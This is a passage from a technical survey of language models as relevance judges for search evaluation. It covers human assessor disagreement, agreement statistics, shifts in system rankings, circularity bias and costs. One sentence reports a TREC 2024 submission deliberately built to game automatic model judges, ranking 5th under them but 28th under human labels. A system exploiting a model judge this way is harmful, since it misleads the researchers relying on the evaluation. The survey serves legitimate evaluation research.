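Panels are more useful as protection against a bad prompt. Someone without human labels cannot know in advance which of three prompts will have a kappa of 0.047, but the combined label was at least as good as the best prompt's, and using it did not require knowing which prompt that was.

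A panel can still be too strict or too lenient, partly because of how it combines labels. The three-model panel's average label was 1.08, still above the human average of 0.90. One team in the challenge ran UMBRELA twice, once with numbers as the grades and once with words, and kept the lower of the two labels because it expected cautious labels to work better on this collection. The average label fell to 0.59, and kappa was 0.274, slightly below the 0.286 of the numeric version alone. Taking the minimum makes a panel stricter, which helps only if its members are too lenient, and these were already too strict.

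## Disagreement among people about what is relevant

The kappa figures so far measure a judge's agreement with one set of human labels, treated as correct. TREC usually gives each query to a single assessor, and a second careful assessor would have labelled many of the same documents differently. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore differences of opinion. The main argument for replacing assessors with models is also based on this disagreement between people.

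### Why careful people disagree

A query gives little information about what the searcher wants. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight retrieval researchers relabel passages from the TREC 2019 collection. Two researchers labeled the passages for each query and wrote down what they thought the searcher needed. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one researcher imagined someone worried about a sibling's future. The other rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the specific types. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the researchers' agreement was close to chance.

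People can also agree on the information need but draw the lines between grades in different places. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both researchers required an exact distance or travel time for the top grade. Lower on the scale, one accepted passages about the cost of travel, while the other required at least the airport's position relative to Paris. Assessors also differed in how they applied the boundary between the two highest grades. In a pilot on ten queries, the original assessors had given 31% of passages a 2 and 1.5% a 3, while the new annotators gave 11% a 2 and 12% a 3. This comparison is rough because the two sets of passages differed in size.

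Background knowledge also affects judgments of relevance. The query "Dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or to a film, and annotators from outside the United States struggled with queries about American life. Nine passages that the original assessors had graded 0 received a 3 from a new annotator. Some of these passages answered the query but called its subject "it" or "they", and annotators differed on whether such passages are relevant on their own.

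### Rankings that survive a change of assessor

In the late 1990s Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested whether such disagreement makes comparisons of search systems unreliable. For each query, two more assessors relabelled a sample of up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that the original assessor had called not relevant. Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does, and found it was about 0.36. With that overlap, two people who each called 100 documents relevant would have only 53 in common.

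Yet the systems kept nearly the same order. Kendall's tau between rankings made with different assessors' labels averaged 0.890, so about one pair of systems in eighteen changed places. The usual explanation is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score on a query without changing their order, and that an assessor's quirks rarely favour the same system on query after query, so averaging over queries removes most of their effect.

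Voorhees's assessors judged long news articles on two grades, using a written description of each information need, about 85 words long. Parry and colleagues repeated the test with short passages, four grades and only the query. Agreement was much lower. In the comparisons that included the original assessor, kappa was between 0.11 and 0.19 on four grades and between 0.28 and 0.31 with the grades merged into two. The ranking of systems was almost exactly as stable as before, with a tau of 0.897.

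The exceptions were mostly among the strongest systems. Rankers built on language models, or trained on their output, changed position the most when the labels changed, and those using GPT-4o to reorder a keyword search fell significantly. Parry and colleagues also scored the new annotators as a search system, by sorting the passages by their average grade and comparing that order with the original labels. This gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best rankers on this collection already score between 0.78 and 0.80, so a further gain may only mean that a system has learned the original assessors' preferences.

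### The argument for replacing the assessor

Put together, these findings seem to license a substitution:

1. Trained assessors disagree about individual documents.
2. The ranking of search systems hardly changes when one assessor replaces another.
3. A model disagrees with an assessor no more than a second person would.
4. A model can therefore replace the assessor, and the ranking will hardly change.

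There is very strong evidence that people disagree about what is relevant. The stability of rankings is also well supported, apart from the reservation about top systems. However, Mohtadi and Mackenzie restate Voorhees's result on the condition that the assessors are qualified. The third claim has to establish that a model is qualified, and most of the dispute is about that claim and whether the conclusion follows from it.

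### Is a model as close as a second person?

On TREC 2019, UMBRELA with GPT-4o appears to agree with the original assessors more closely than Parry's researchers did. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-grade kappa of 0.36 between UMBRELA and the original assessors, about twice the best figure for Parry's researchers. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers relabelled a sample with most of the irrelevant passages left out, and kappa depends on the mix of grades. The TREC 2019 labels have also been public for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them.

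Agreement between people about relevance varies a great deal. Thomas and colleagues calculated a two-grade kappa of 0.52 for trained assessors, compared with roughly 0.3 for Parry's researchers. A language model with a kappa of 0.4 would therefore be a worse judge than a second person on Thomas's collection but a better one on Parry's.

Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that some models agreed with people about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier research, but the models still called more passages relevant than people did. This makes a model's "not relevant" label more trustworthy than its "relevant" label.

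*NormasTCU* (2026), a collection in Brazilian Portuguese with three grades, is a more direct test because several people labelled each query–document pair. Every model gave fewer 0s than any of the human annotators, which puts the models outside the range of variation among people on that measure. On the 225 pairs where people's labels differed by one grade, every model matched at least one person in at least 73% of cases. Picking grades at random would match in 67% of cases, because two of the three grades count as a match on such a pair.

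*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) found similar evidence in image search. It asked OpenAI's o3 whether images matched a caption and concluded that the model was close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one. On one collection, a human expert also accepted 83% of the pairs that o3 accepted, but o3 missed a third of the pairs that the expert accepted. On the other collection, o3 was less conservative with the same prompt.

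### Why shared errors do more harm

Even if a model disagreed with an assessor exactly as often as a second person would, Voorhees's result would not necessarily apply to the model, because the result depends on the pattern of disagreements as well as their number. People's disagreements are partly personal, and a TREC collection divides its queries among several people. A single model judges every query, so any preference it has affects judgments across the whole collection.

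Models also share preferences with one another, as Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors*. Keller and colleagues warn that this agreement may produce a biased picture of relevance. In their experiment, four open models that saw only the query had a Fleiss' kappa (chance-corrected agreement among more than two labellers) of 0.39 on TREC 2019. For Parry's two researchers and the original assessor, kappa was between 0.17 and 0.28 on four relevance grades and between 0.31 and 0.44 on two. If the models' figure uses four grades, they agree with one another clearly more than the people do, and if it uses two, about equally.

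Suppose three labellers each give the wrong yes-or-no label to 20% of documents. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of documents, and a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%, so a unanimous label is strong evidence. If they always make the same errors, both figures are 20%, and a unanimous label is no more reliable than a single labeller's, even though the labels agree perfectly.

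The same problem affects the test that reassured researchers about human assessors, which replaces one assessor with another and checks whether the ranking of systems changes. When the assessors are models, an unchanged ranking shows little if both favour the same kind of document. Their shared preference gives one system an advantage that does not average out over more queries. Replacing one person with another would expose a personal preference of this kind, because the second person is unlikely to share it.

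The size of this advantage depends on the systems compared. Otero (2024) found that many systems ranked much lower under model labels than under human ones. Soboroff objects that a judge is itself a retrieval system, which concerns the same weakness because the systems most similar to the judge share most of its preferences.

### The TREC 2025 judging task

TREC added a judging task in 2025. Five groups submitted 36 sets of labels for 22 long queries, using the 0 to 4 scale for how many parts of a question a document covers. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best sets reached "agreement fractions" of 0.30 to 0.34 and conclude that agreement with the human assessors was limited.

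These figures are agreement fractions. The results list kappa in a separate column, where the highest value is 0.21. Two runs with an agreement fraction of 0.32 have kappas of 0.00 and 0.01, which is no better than chance. Sorting by kappa gives a very different order. For example, a GPT-4.1 run whose agreement fraction of 0.21 is among the lowest has the second-highest kappa, 0.19.

The agreement fraction most likely counts pairs of documents that the judge and the assessor put in the same order, rather than identical labels. The overview describes the evaluation as a count of "pairwise agreement, ties, and disagreements", and it gives agreement fractions for two runs for which it gives no kappa. Another GPT-4.1 run has a fraction of 0.18 and a kappa of 0.15. If 18% were the share of identical labels, the share expected by chance would have to be under 4%, which could only happen if the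 judge and the assessors almost never used the same grades. If the fraction does count ordered pairs, a judge that gives many documents the same grade would score low without contradicting the assessor, so a fraction of 0.34 does not mean that one label in three is right.

The best kappa of 0.21 is well below the 0.31 to 0.37 that UMBRELA reached on older collections. Exact matches are harder with five grades than with four. The organisers' prompt also told the models to lower a grade by one or two for off-topic material, a rule missing from the published scale for human assessors. The overview reports no second set of human labels, so we cannot tell whether another person would have agreed more closely with NIST's labels. The results are another example of how weak agreement on labels can still produce a similar ranking of systems. When the organisers scored the 46 retrieval runs with labels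 from a group of models, the same two runs came first and second on nDCG@30 as with NIST's labels.

### Experts side with the models on podcasts

When a language model and a human assessor disagree, the mistake can also be the assessor's. Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (*Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, 2026) had GPT-4o and four smaller open models relabel about 18,000 pairs of queries and two-minute podcast segments from 2020 and 2021. In 826 pairs, the models' majority label and the TREC label were more than two grades apart. Three senior retrieval researchers independently judged a random sample of 22 of these pairs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each expert.

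| | With the other two experts | With the models' majority | With the TREC assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.66 |
| Expert 2 | 0.67, 0.82 | 0.86 | −0.77 |
| Expert 3 | 0.73, 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.55 |

The experts agreed with the models about as much as with one another, and systematically disagreed with the original assessors. This is the best evidence here that models sometimes agree with each other because they are right.

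However, the experts judged only 826 pairs, under 5% of the total. These were the sharpest conflicts, so they are likely to over-represent the assessors' worst mistakes, and they don't include ordinary one-grade disagreements. The TREC assessors could also listen to the audio and read the text before and after each segment, but Mansour and colleagues do not say whether the experts could. If the experts saw only the segment's transcript, they would tend to side with models that had been given the same text.

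In nearly all the extreme disagreements, the models rated the document higher than the assessor did. The assessor gave a 0 and every model gave at least a 2 in 11.4% of pairs in 2021, compared with 2.5% in 2020. The assessor gave a 2 or 3 and the models gave a 0 in 28 pairs in 2021 and 11 in 2020. As a result, the human and model rankings of systems agreed less in 2021. Tau between them was 0.41 to 0.62, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 in 2020, and the top system fell by four to six places.

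Mansour and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the 2021 human labels. That is plausible, because one assessor labelled all the segments for each query, so an unusual reading of a query would affect all its labels. But they also saw signs that the models favoured systems based on keyword matching. With one model's labels, a plain keyword search rose from 18th to 9th place in 2021. Twenty-two relabelled pairs are too few to tell whether the human labels were poor or the models share a preference.

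### Writing out the need before judging

If much of the disagreement comes from the query, a fuller statement of what the searcher needs should reduce it. Older TREC collections include a description of what the searcher wants and a narrative that defines which documents count as relevant. Keller and colleagues had language models write both for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, which came without them. Four open models then labelled the passages. The human row gives the share of passages that the assessors judged relevant.

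| What the models received | Fleiss' kappa, 2019 | Fleiss' kappa, 2020 | Called relevant, 2019 | Called relevant, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.39 | 0.43 | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Query and description | 0.42 | 0.46 | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Query and narrative | 0.44 | 0.47 | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.49 | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Human assessors | – | – | 44.3% | 31.7% |

The models agreed more with one another and called fewer passages relevant. Most of this change came from the narrative, probably because it specifies what to exclude. With the full version, the share of passages the models called relevant moved only about two fifths of the way to the human share. "Relevant" here appears to mean any grade above 0, since people gave 68% of the 2020 passages a 0. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from passages that are merely on the topic.

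Models can agree more without judging better, because four judges that read the same guess about the searcher's need will share its mistakes. Agreement with people is the more useful test, and it depended heavily on the source of the written need. With only the query, GPT-OSS-120B had a four-grade kappa of 0.41 on TREC 2019 and 0.39 on TREC 2020. With a need that a model had written from the query alone, kappa was 0.37 and 0.40. Average error fell from 0.67 to 0.58 in 2019 and from 0.61 to 0.48 in 2020, as one would expect from a less lenient judge. Kappa rose clearly, to 0.46 and 0.45, only when the model that wrote the need also saw a passage that people had called relevant and one that they had not.

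The third collection, Robust04, has descriptions and narratives written by the assessors. With these, the same judge reached a kappa of 0.56 on three grades. With a description of the need that a model had written from the query alone, it reached 0.31, and with labelled examples added, 0.44 at best. The assessors' own accounts of the need therefore led to higher agreement than the model-written ones.

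## Effects on comparisons between search systems

A wrong label matters to someone comparing search systems only if it changes which system wins or whether the gap between them looks real. Some errors can do neither. Suppose a judge grades every document one grade too high. The DCG of a list of $k$ documents becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i+1}{\log_2(i+1)}=\mathrm{DCG@}k+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

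The added sum is the same for every list of a given length. It is 2.13 for three documents and 4.54 for ten, so all systems' scores rise equally and the gaps between them don't change.

### When leniency changes the winner

Real judges cannot raise every grade, because the scale stops at 3. Take two systems that each return three documents for one query.

| | People's grades | DCG@3 | Lenient judge's grades | DCG@3 |
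|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 3, 1, 1 | 4.13 |
| System B | 1, 1, 1 | 2.13 | 2, 2, 2 | 4.26 |

System A found the exact answer and system B found only loosely related passages, but B wins under the lenient judge. A's best document already had the top grade, so the judge could not raise its score. The small open models that Yu and colleagues tested tended to be too lenient in this way. The result also depends on the gain function, since A keeps its lead by 8.13 to 6.39 if DCG uses the steeper gain $2^{rel}-1$.

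Even a uniform shift can change which system wins once scores are normalised and averaged over queries. Adding the same constant $c$ to both systems' DCG and to the ideal DCG on a query multiplies the gap between their normalised scores by $\mathrm{IDCG}/(\mathrm{IDCG}+c)$. This shrinks the gap most on queries with few relevant documents, so those queries have less influence on the average.

Suppose one query has three documents of grade 2. System A returns one of them in its top three results (grades 2, 0, 0), and system B returns two (2, 2, 0). A second query has a single relevant document, of grade 1, which A ranks first and B ranks second. The table gives nDCG@3.

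| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people's grades | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| B, people's grades | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| A, every grade one higher | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B, every grade one higher | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The same shift can cause larger errors in metrics that only count relevant documents. If a grade of 1 is enough to count as relevant, the shift makes every document relevant and gives every system perfect precision.

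### Whole systems and single queries at TREC 2024

TREC 2024 provides the largest test of how often such reversals happen in practice. NIST's assessors worked in three ways, each on different queries. For 27 queries, they labelled every pooled passage by hand. For 29, UMBRELA first removed the passages it had graded 0, and the assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades. For 30 more, the assessors received the passages left after the same filtering, grouped by UMBRELA's grade, and corrected the grades. UMBRELA also labelled passages for all 301 queries without human help.

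Upadhyay and colleagues then ranked the 77 runs twice, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the assessors' labels for the same queries. The first number in each table cell is the tau between the two rankings when each run's score is averaged over all the queries. The second is the tau computed for each query and then averaged. Recall@100 is the share of a query's relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results.

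| How the assessors worked | nDCG@20 | nDCG@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely by hand | 0.890 / 0.553 | 0.944 / 0.767 | 0.929 / 0.829 |
| After UMBRELA's filter | 0.885 / 0.616 | 0.922 / 0.783 | 0.931 / 0.873 |
| Correcting UMBRELA's grades | 0.867 / 0.718 | 0.943 / 0.829 | 0.919 / 0.880 |

When UMBRELA's labels replaced entirely manual ones, about one pair of runs in eighteen changed order by nDCG@20 over all the queries, and more than one pair in five did on a single query. UMBRELA's labels are therefore much safer for choosing between systems than for finding the queries on which a system fails. Agreement also fell when Upadhyay and colleagues used random thirds of the 27 queries, with the average tau for nDCG@20 dropping from 0.890 to 0.768.

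Human assessors graded more strictly than UMBRELA. For the queries that they labelled entirely by hand, assessors gave a 0 to an average of 172 passages per query, and UMBRELA gave a 0 to 108. Both gave a 3 to 263 passages, but UMBRELA gave a 3 to another 384 passages that the assessors gave a 2. Some of the gap arose because UMBRELA inferred what a passage left unstated. One passage described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him, and UMBRELA gave it a 3 while the assessor gave it a 0.

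Upadhyay and colleagues also conclude that human help brought no obvious benefit over fully automatic labels, although the filter cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. The evidence is thin. No query was labelled both by hand and with assistance, so they had to compare system rankings across different sets of queries. The higher single-query figures for corrected grades don't show that the labels were better, because assessors who start from UMBRELA's grades tend to stay close to them. No second assessor relabelled any query, so there is no figure for two human assessors to compare with the 0.890.

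### The best systems and significant differences

Kendall's tau gives no extra weight to the top of the ranking, so Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined the best systems separately in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used the TREC collections from 2019 to 2023, in which human assessors had labelled only some of each year's queries and GPT-4 had labelled the others.

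For nDCG, tau between the two rankings was between 0.80 and 0.90. A second measure, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical and depends mostly on the top three or four systems, ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. For average precision, which ignores relevance grades, this second measure never rose above 0.52 and fell to 0.11 in 2019. Some runs moved by more than 40 places.

Otero and colleagues also tested which differences were statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to the choice of queries. Of the pairs of runs whose nDCG did not differ significantly under the human labels, 54% to 94% differed significantly under GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 had labelled more queries, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of queries, the range fell to 36% to 67%.

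The labels may not be the main cause of these high rates of false findings, because the people and GPT-4 labelled different queries. Suppose one system is slightly better than another, and a test on 50 queries detects this half the time. A flawless assessor who labelled two separate sets of 50 queries would then reach conflicting conclusions half the time. The same problem affects the changes of rank. Comparing two halves of the human-labelled queries would show how much disagreement arises without any model.

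McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025), in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, avoided this problem by using the same queries for both sets of labels. Their judge was Llama 3 with a prompt based on Bing's. They also corrected for the number of tests, since hundreds of comparisons will produce some significant results by chance.

| Pairs of systems | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
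|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 465 | 1,711 |
| Significant with human labels | 173 | 714 |
| Significant with both sets of labels | 88 | 330 |
| Significant only with the model's labels | 0 | 3 |

Here, by contrast, the judge almost never reported a difference that the human labels did not support, but it missed about half of the differences that they did. Among the pairs of systems for which it found no significant difference, the human labels showed one for 23% in 2019 and 28% in 2020. Someone using such a judge could trust a significant improvement, but the absence of one would not be a good reason to abandon a new system.

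### Which metrics keep the ranking

*NormasTCU* tested how much the agreement between system rankings depends on the metric. It ranked 15 search systems on 46 queries over Brazilian legal documents. Four experts had labelled the documents, and their average grades served as the reference. Three models, each with two prompts, produced six more sets of labels. Besides nDCG@10 and P@10, the study used R@10, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top ten, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. The table gives tau with the reference ranking.

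| Metric | Six model judges | Each expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.94, 0.54, 0.92, 0.54 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.92, 0.79, 0.85, 0.77 |
| P@10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.90, 0.67, 0.85, 0.86 |
| R@10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.92, 0.16, 0.89, 0.30 |

The models reached a tau of 0.9 in many cases for nDCG@10 and MRR, but never for the other two metrics. When they had to justify each grade first, all three reached at least 0.90 for nDCG@10, although GPT-5 mini did slightly better without the justification (0.92 against 0.90). Every model judge beat two of the four experts on that metric. But those two experts had skipped 99 and 87 of the 812 query–document pairs, and each expert's grades were part of the reference, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a model can replace a careful person.

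P@10 was fragile partly because the systems were so close. Their scores ran from 0.137 to 0.191, a difference of 25 documents over 46 queries with ten places each. Only two documents separated first place from third, so a few changed labels could reorder the systems. R@10 has a similar weakness, since there were only about 6.5 relevant or partly relevant documents per query. At TREC 2024, where queries had far more relevant passages and the metric covered the first 100 results, recall gave a stable ranking.

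MRR isn't always a safe choice. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used UMBRELA's labels to rank the runs submitted to five TREC collections. In every year, tau was lower for MRR@10 (0.77 to 0.87) than for mean average precision (0.85 to 0.95). A team should therefore check a judge on the metric it plans to report.

### Changing the judge

Without human labels, the obvious way to check a conclusion is to repeat the comparison with another judge. The best test of this check used chatbot answers rather than retrieved documents. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers that users had already voted on. Before seeing the results, they predicted that the median tau between the models' and the users' rankings of nine chatbots would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Tau was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5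 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

Users' votes showed a significant winner in 23 pairs of chatbots. Haiku and Flash-Lite each chose that winner in 22 pairs and got the same pair wrong, so using both was no better than using one. Luna reached a significant conclusion for 14 pairs and was right about seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no answer for the other 15 pairs. A second judge can filter out a bad judge's mistakes, but without human votes one cannot tell whether two judges agree because both are good or because both make the same mistake.

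Collecting more verdicts did not help when the judge was poorly aligned with users. For 16 of the 23 pairs, Luna's verdicts did not reliably settle on the users' winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

### Judges that favour similar systems

A judge's errors distort a comparison most when one of the systems makes the same errors. An evaluation is *circular* if the judge rewards a system's mistakes because both use the same model or similar ones. This situation is common because many search systems now use a language model as a *reranker*, which reorders the results of a first search that takes less compute.

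In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Krisztian Balog and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for it. They had several language models rerank the top 100 passages from a keyword search on TREC 2019 and 2020. They also built "oracle" rankings from the human labels, one in perfect order and others with deliberate mistakes. Gemini models then judged all the rankings with the UMBRELA prompt. The table gives nDCG@10 based on the human labels and on Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments.

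| Ranking | 2019, people | 2019, Gemini | 2020, people | 2020, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| Weakest language model reranker | 0.673 | 0.881 | 0.639 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as reranker | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| Same, first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

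The perfectly sorted list beats every reranker by a wide margin when scored with human labels, but falls below all of them when scored with Gemini's judgments. Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias towards rankers built on language models.

Part of the reversal would appear with any new judge. A list sorted by one assessor's labels gets the highest possible score when evaluated with those labels, and loses that advantage when evaluated with someone else's. When Parry and colleagues sorted passages by new human annotators' grades, the ranking scored only 0.81 against the original labels. Scoring the same rankings with a second person's labels would show how much of the effect is specific to models.

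A comparison between two rerankers is better evidence of favouritism. On the 2020 queries, a reranker based on Google's FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than one based on Gemini 1.5 Flash when people labelled the documents (0.718 to 0.699), but the difference was not significant. When Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled them, the Flash reranker scored significantly higher (0.933 to 0.917). It also scored significantly higher with Pro's labels on the 2019 queries.

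The judges also made errors when comparing only the oracle rankings, where bias towards a reranker could not be the cause. All the differences among these six rankings were significant under the human labels, yet on the 2019 queries the three larger Gemini judges each put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. The judges did not favour text that a model had written. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in the perfectly sorted lists, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores for those lists did not change significantly.

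Meng and colleagues used eight rerankers from three families as judges and had each one score all eight, plus the keyword search they started from. Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own reranker and then to others in the same family. A judge's high score for its own reranker is almost guaranteed, because a system that sorts documents by its own relevance estimates will nearly always look perfect when those estimates also supply the labels. The high scores within a family are more informative, as is a bias between families. Two older families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, gave each other high scores but scored the newer Rank1 much lower, sometimes near the keyword search.

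Human labels put Rank1 at a disadvantage too, because unlabelled passages count as irrelevant. On TREC 2019 to 2021, people had labelled only 71% to 88% of the passages in Rank1's top ten, compared with at least 94% for the other rerankers. Its low score with human labels may therefore partly reflect missing labels.

The usual defence against circularity is to use a judge from a different model family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which evaluates written reports instead of ranked documents, found that such a judge withstood a test for circularity when the evaluation also tied its questions to source documents. For retrieval, the defence is only partly effective, because models from different companies make some of the same errors about relevance.

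When everyone can run the judge, people can also deliberately manipulate its results. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz built a submission to TREC 2024 to do this. It ranked 5th with automatic labels and 28th with manual ones, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*.

### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff argues that no system can outscore the judge, because metrics such as nDCG give their highest score to a list sorted by the judge's own labels. The same limit applies to all evaluation against an answer key. He adds that new models will look worse than old ones, because they will retrieve good documents that the old judge rejected.

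Human labels also set a ceiling on measured performance. Soboroff accepts this and argues that human performance is the right ceiling because search systems exist to extend people's ability to find information. He also argues that a test against one person's labels cannot show that a system is better than that person, and he regards reported "super-human" scores on such tests as measurement error.

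In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from the TREC pools and labelled them relevant, which made the best systems look like the worst. Like relevant documents, which tend to appear in many systems' results, the randomly chosen ones were often found by many systems, whereas the best systems earn their lead by finding documents that others miss. McKechnie and colleagues tested popularity-based labels on newer runs and got a Kendall's tau of 0.23 on TREC 2019 and 0.53 on TREC 2020. Llama 3's labels gave about 0.85 on both, so they reflect much more than popularity.

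The proof limits the highest possible score, but it does not stop a judge from ordering systems correctly, even systems better than itself. Suppose a system labels a share $a$ of documents correctly as relevant or not, the judge labels a share $j$ correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on a share

$$aj+(1-a)(1-j)$$

of the documents, which increases with $a$ whenever the judge is right more than half the time. If the judge is right on 80% of documents, a system that is right on 90% agrees with it on 74%, and a system that is right on 80% agrees on 68%. The better system wins, although it is better than the judge.

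That changes when the weaker system shares the judge's errors. If $w$ is the share of documents that both get wrong, the 80% system agrees with the judge on $0.6+2w$ of them. It scores higher than the better system once $w$ exceeds 0.07, meaning the judge is also wrong on more than 35% of the documents that the system gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 20%. A system built on the judge's own model could easily share enough errors to pass the threshold.

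Soboroff accepts model-made labels if the judge has learned from human labels for the same queries and the systems under test have not, because the judge then has information that makes its errors different from theirs. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) takes this approach, training a small add-on to a ranking model for each query on one assessor's labels. When the evaluation covered more than the top ten results, the trained judges did significantly better than every prompted model in the comparison.

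## What judging costs and how to cut it

A typical TREC track employs six contractors for two to four weeks, which comes to 480 to 960 hours at 40 hours a week each. If an hour costs $30, their labour costs $14,400 to $28,800, or roughly $1.25 to $2.50 per label for a track that produced 11,400 labels. Soboroff points out that somebody also has to train and monitor the contractors and write the software they use. A language model costs a fraction of a cent per label, so it is plainly cheaper for one pass over an ordinary test collection. Its cost starts to matter when a team repeats every call, compares documents in pairs, lets the model reason at length or labels many millions of documents.

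### Counting calls and tokens

Providers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a judge labels $N$ documents $m$ times each and reads $B$ documents per call. The cost is

$$C=N\,m\left[\left(\frac{I}{B}+D\right)p_{\text{in}}+O\,p_{\text{out}}\right]$$

where $I$ is the length of the instructions and query, $D$ the length of a document, $O$ the number of tokens written per label, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the two prices. The number of calls is $Nm/B$. The batch size $B$ divides only the instructions, so batching saves calls and repeated instructions, but the judge still reads every passage in full.

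*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the UMBRELA prompt on GPT-4o from which we can estimate $I$ and $D$. Judging 20,277 passages from TREC 2024 took 13.3 million input tokens, or 656 per label. The passages averaged 363 tokens, which leaves about 290 for the instructions and the query. On TREC 2020 the judge used only 360 input tokens per label, so if the instructions and query took the same 290, a passage took about 70. About four fifths of the input cost on TREC 2020 therefore went to the instructions and query, and the instructions were the same for every label.

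The table applies these estimates (290 tokens of instructions, 70 per passage) to a single query.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passages, one per call | 100 | 36,000 |
| 100 passages, every pair in both orders | 9,900 | 4.3 million |
| 90 passages, one per call, 15 times | 1,350 | 486,000 |
| 90 passages, batches of 30, 15 times | 45 | 108,000 |

Comparing all pairs for this one query takes more tokens than labelling the whole TREC 2020 collection one passage at a time. Labelling passages in batches of 30 instead cuts the calls by 97% and the tokens by 78%. With passages as long as those of TREC 2024, the same batches would cut the tokens by only 43%.

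Fewer calls also save time. Korikov and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 15.3 times slower when it judged legal passages one at a time than when it judged them in batches.

### One collection at current prices

The TREC 2020 collection has 54 queries and 11,386 labels. The cheap model here is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Yotta Labs (2026). The flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, which *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists at $8 and $40. The table assumes the 4.1 million input tokens GPT-4o used and ten output tokens per label. The totals are approximate because other models split text into tokens a little differently.

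| How the judge labels all 11,386 passages | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One per call | $0.47 | $37 |
| One per call, with 500 tokens of reasoning | $3.30 | $260 |
| Batches of 30 | $0.15 | $12 |
| One per call, 15 times | $7 | $560 |
| Batches of 30, 15 times | $2.20 | $177 |
| One per call, 15 times, with reasoning | $49 | $3,900 |

Reasoning makes judging seven times as expensive for both models because it adds output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens. To save money, a team should look at the length of the answers before shortening the documents.

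Every cost in the table is well below that of human assessors, and most are too small to justify engineering work to reduce them. Larger jobs can justify that effort. For 100 million labels of the same kind, one pass costs about $4,100 with Luna and $330,000 with Astra.

The cheap model is worth using only if its labels are good enough. In Han and Kim's test on chatbot answers, Luna agreed with users' votes less than any other judge did, though the test did not cover relevance labels.

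### Discounts and summaries

Two discounts lower the cost of judging without changing the prompt. The first is for customers who can wait for batch processing, in which the provider works through a large file of separate requests when it has capacity. Anthropic charges half price for this. Unlike batched judging, it still allows each request to contain a single passage. The second discount is for caching, in which the provider stores the opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt repeats it. Cached input for Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. At Anthropic it costs 10% of the normal price or less, and customers can combine the two discounts.

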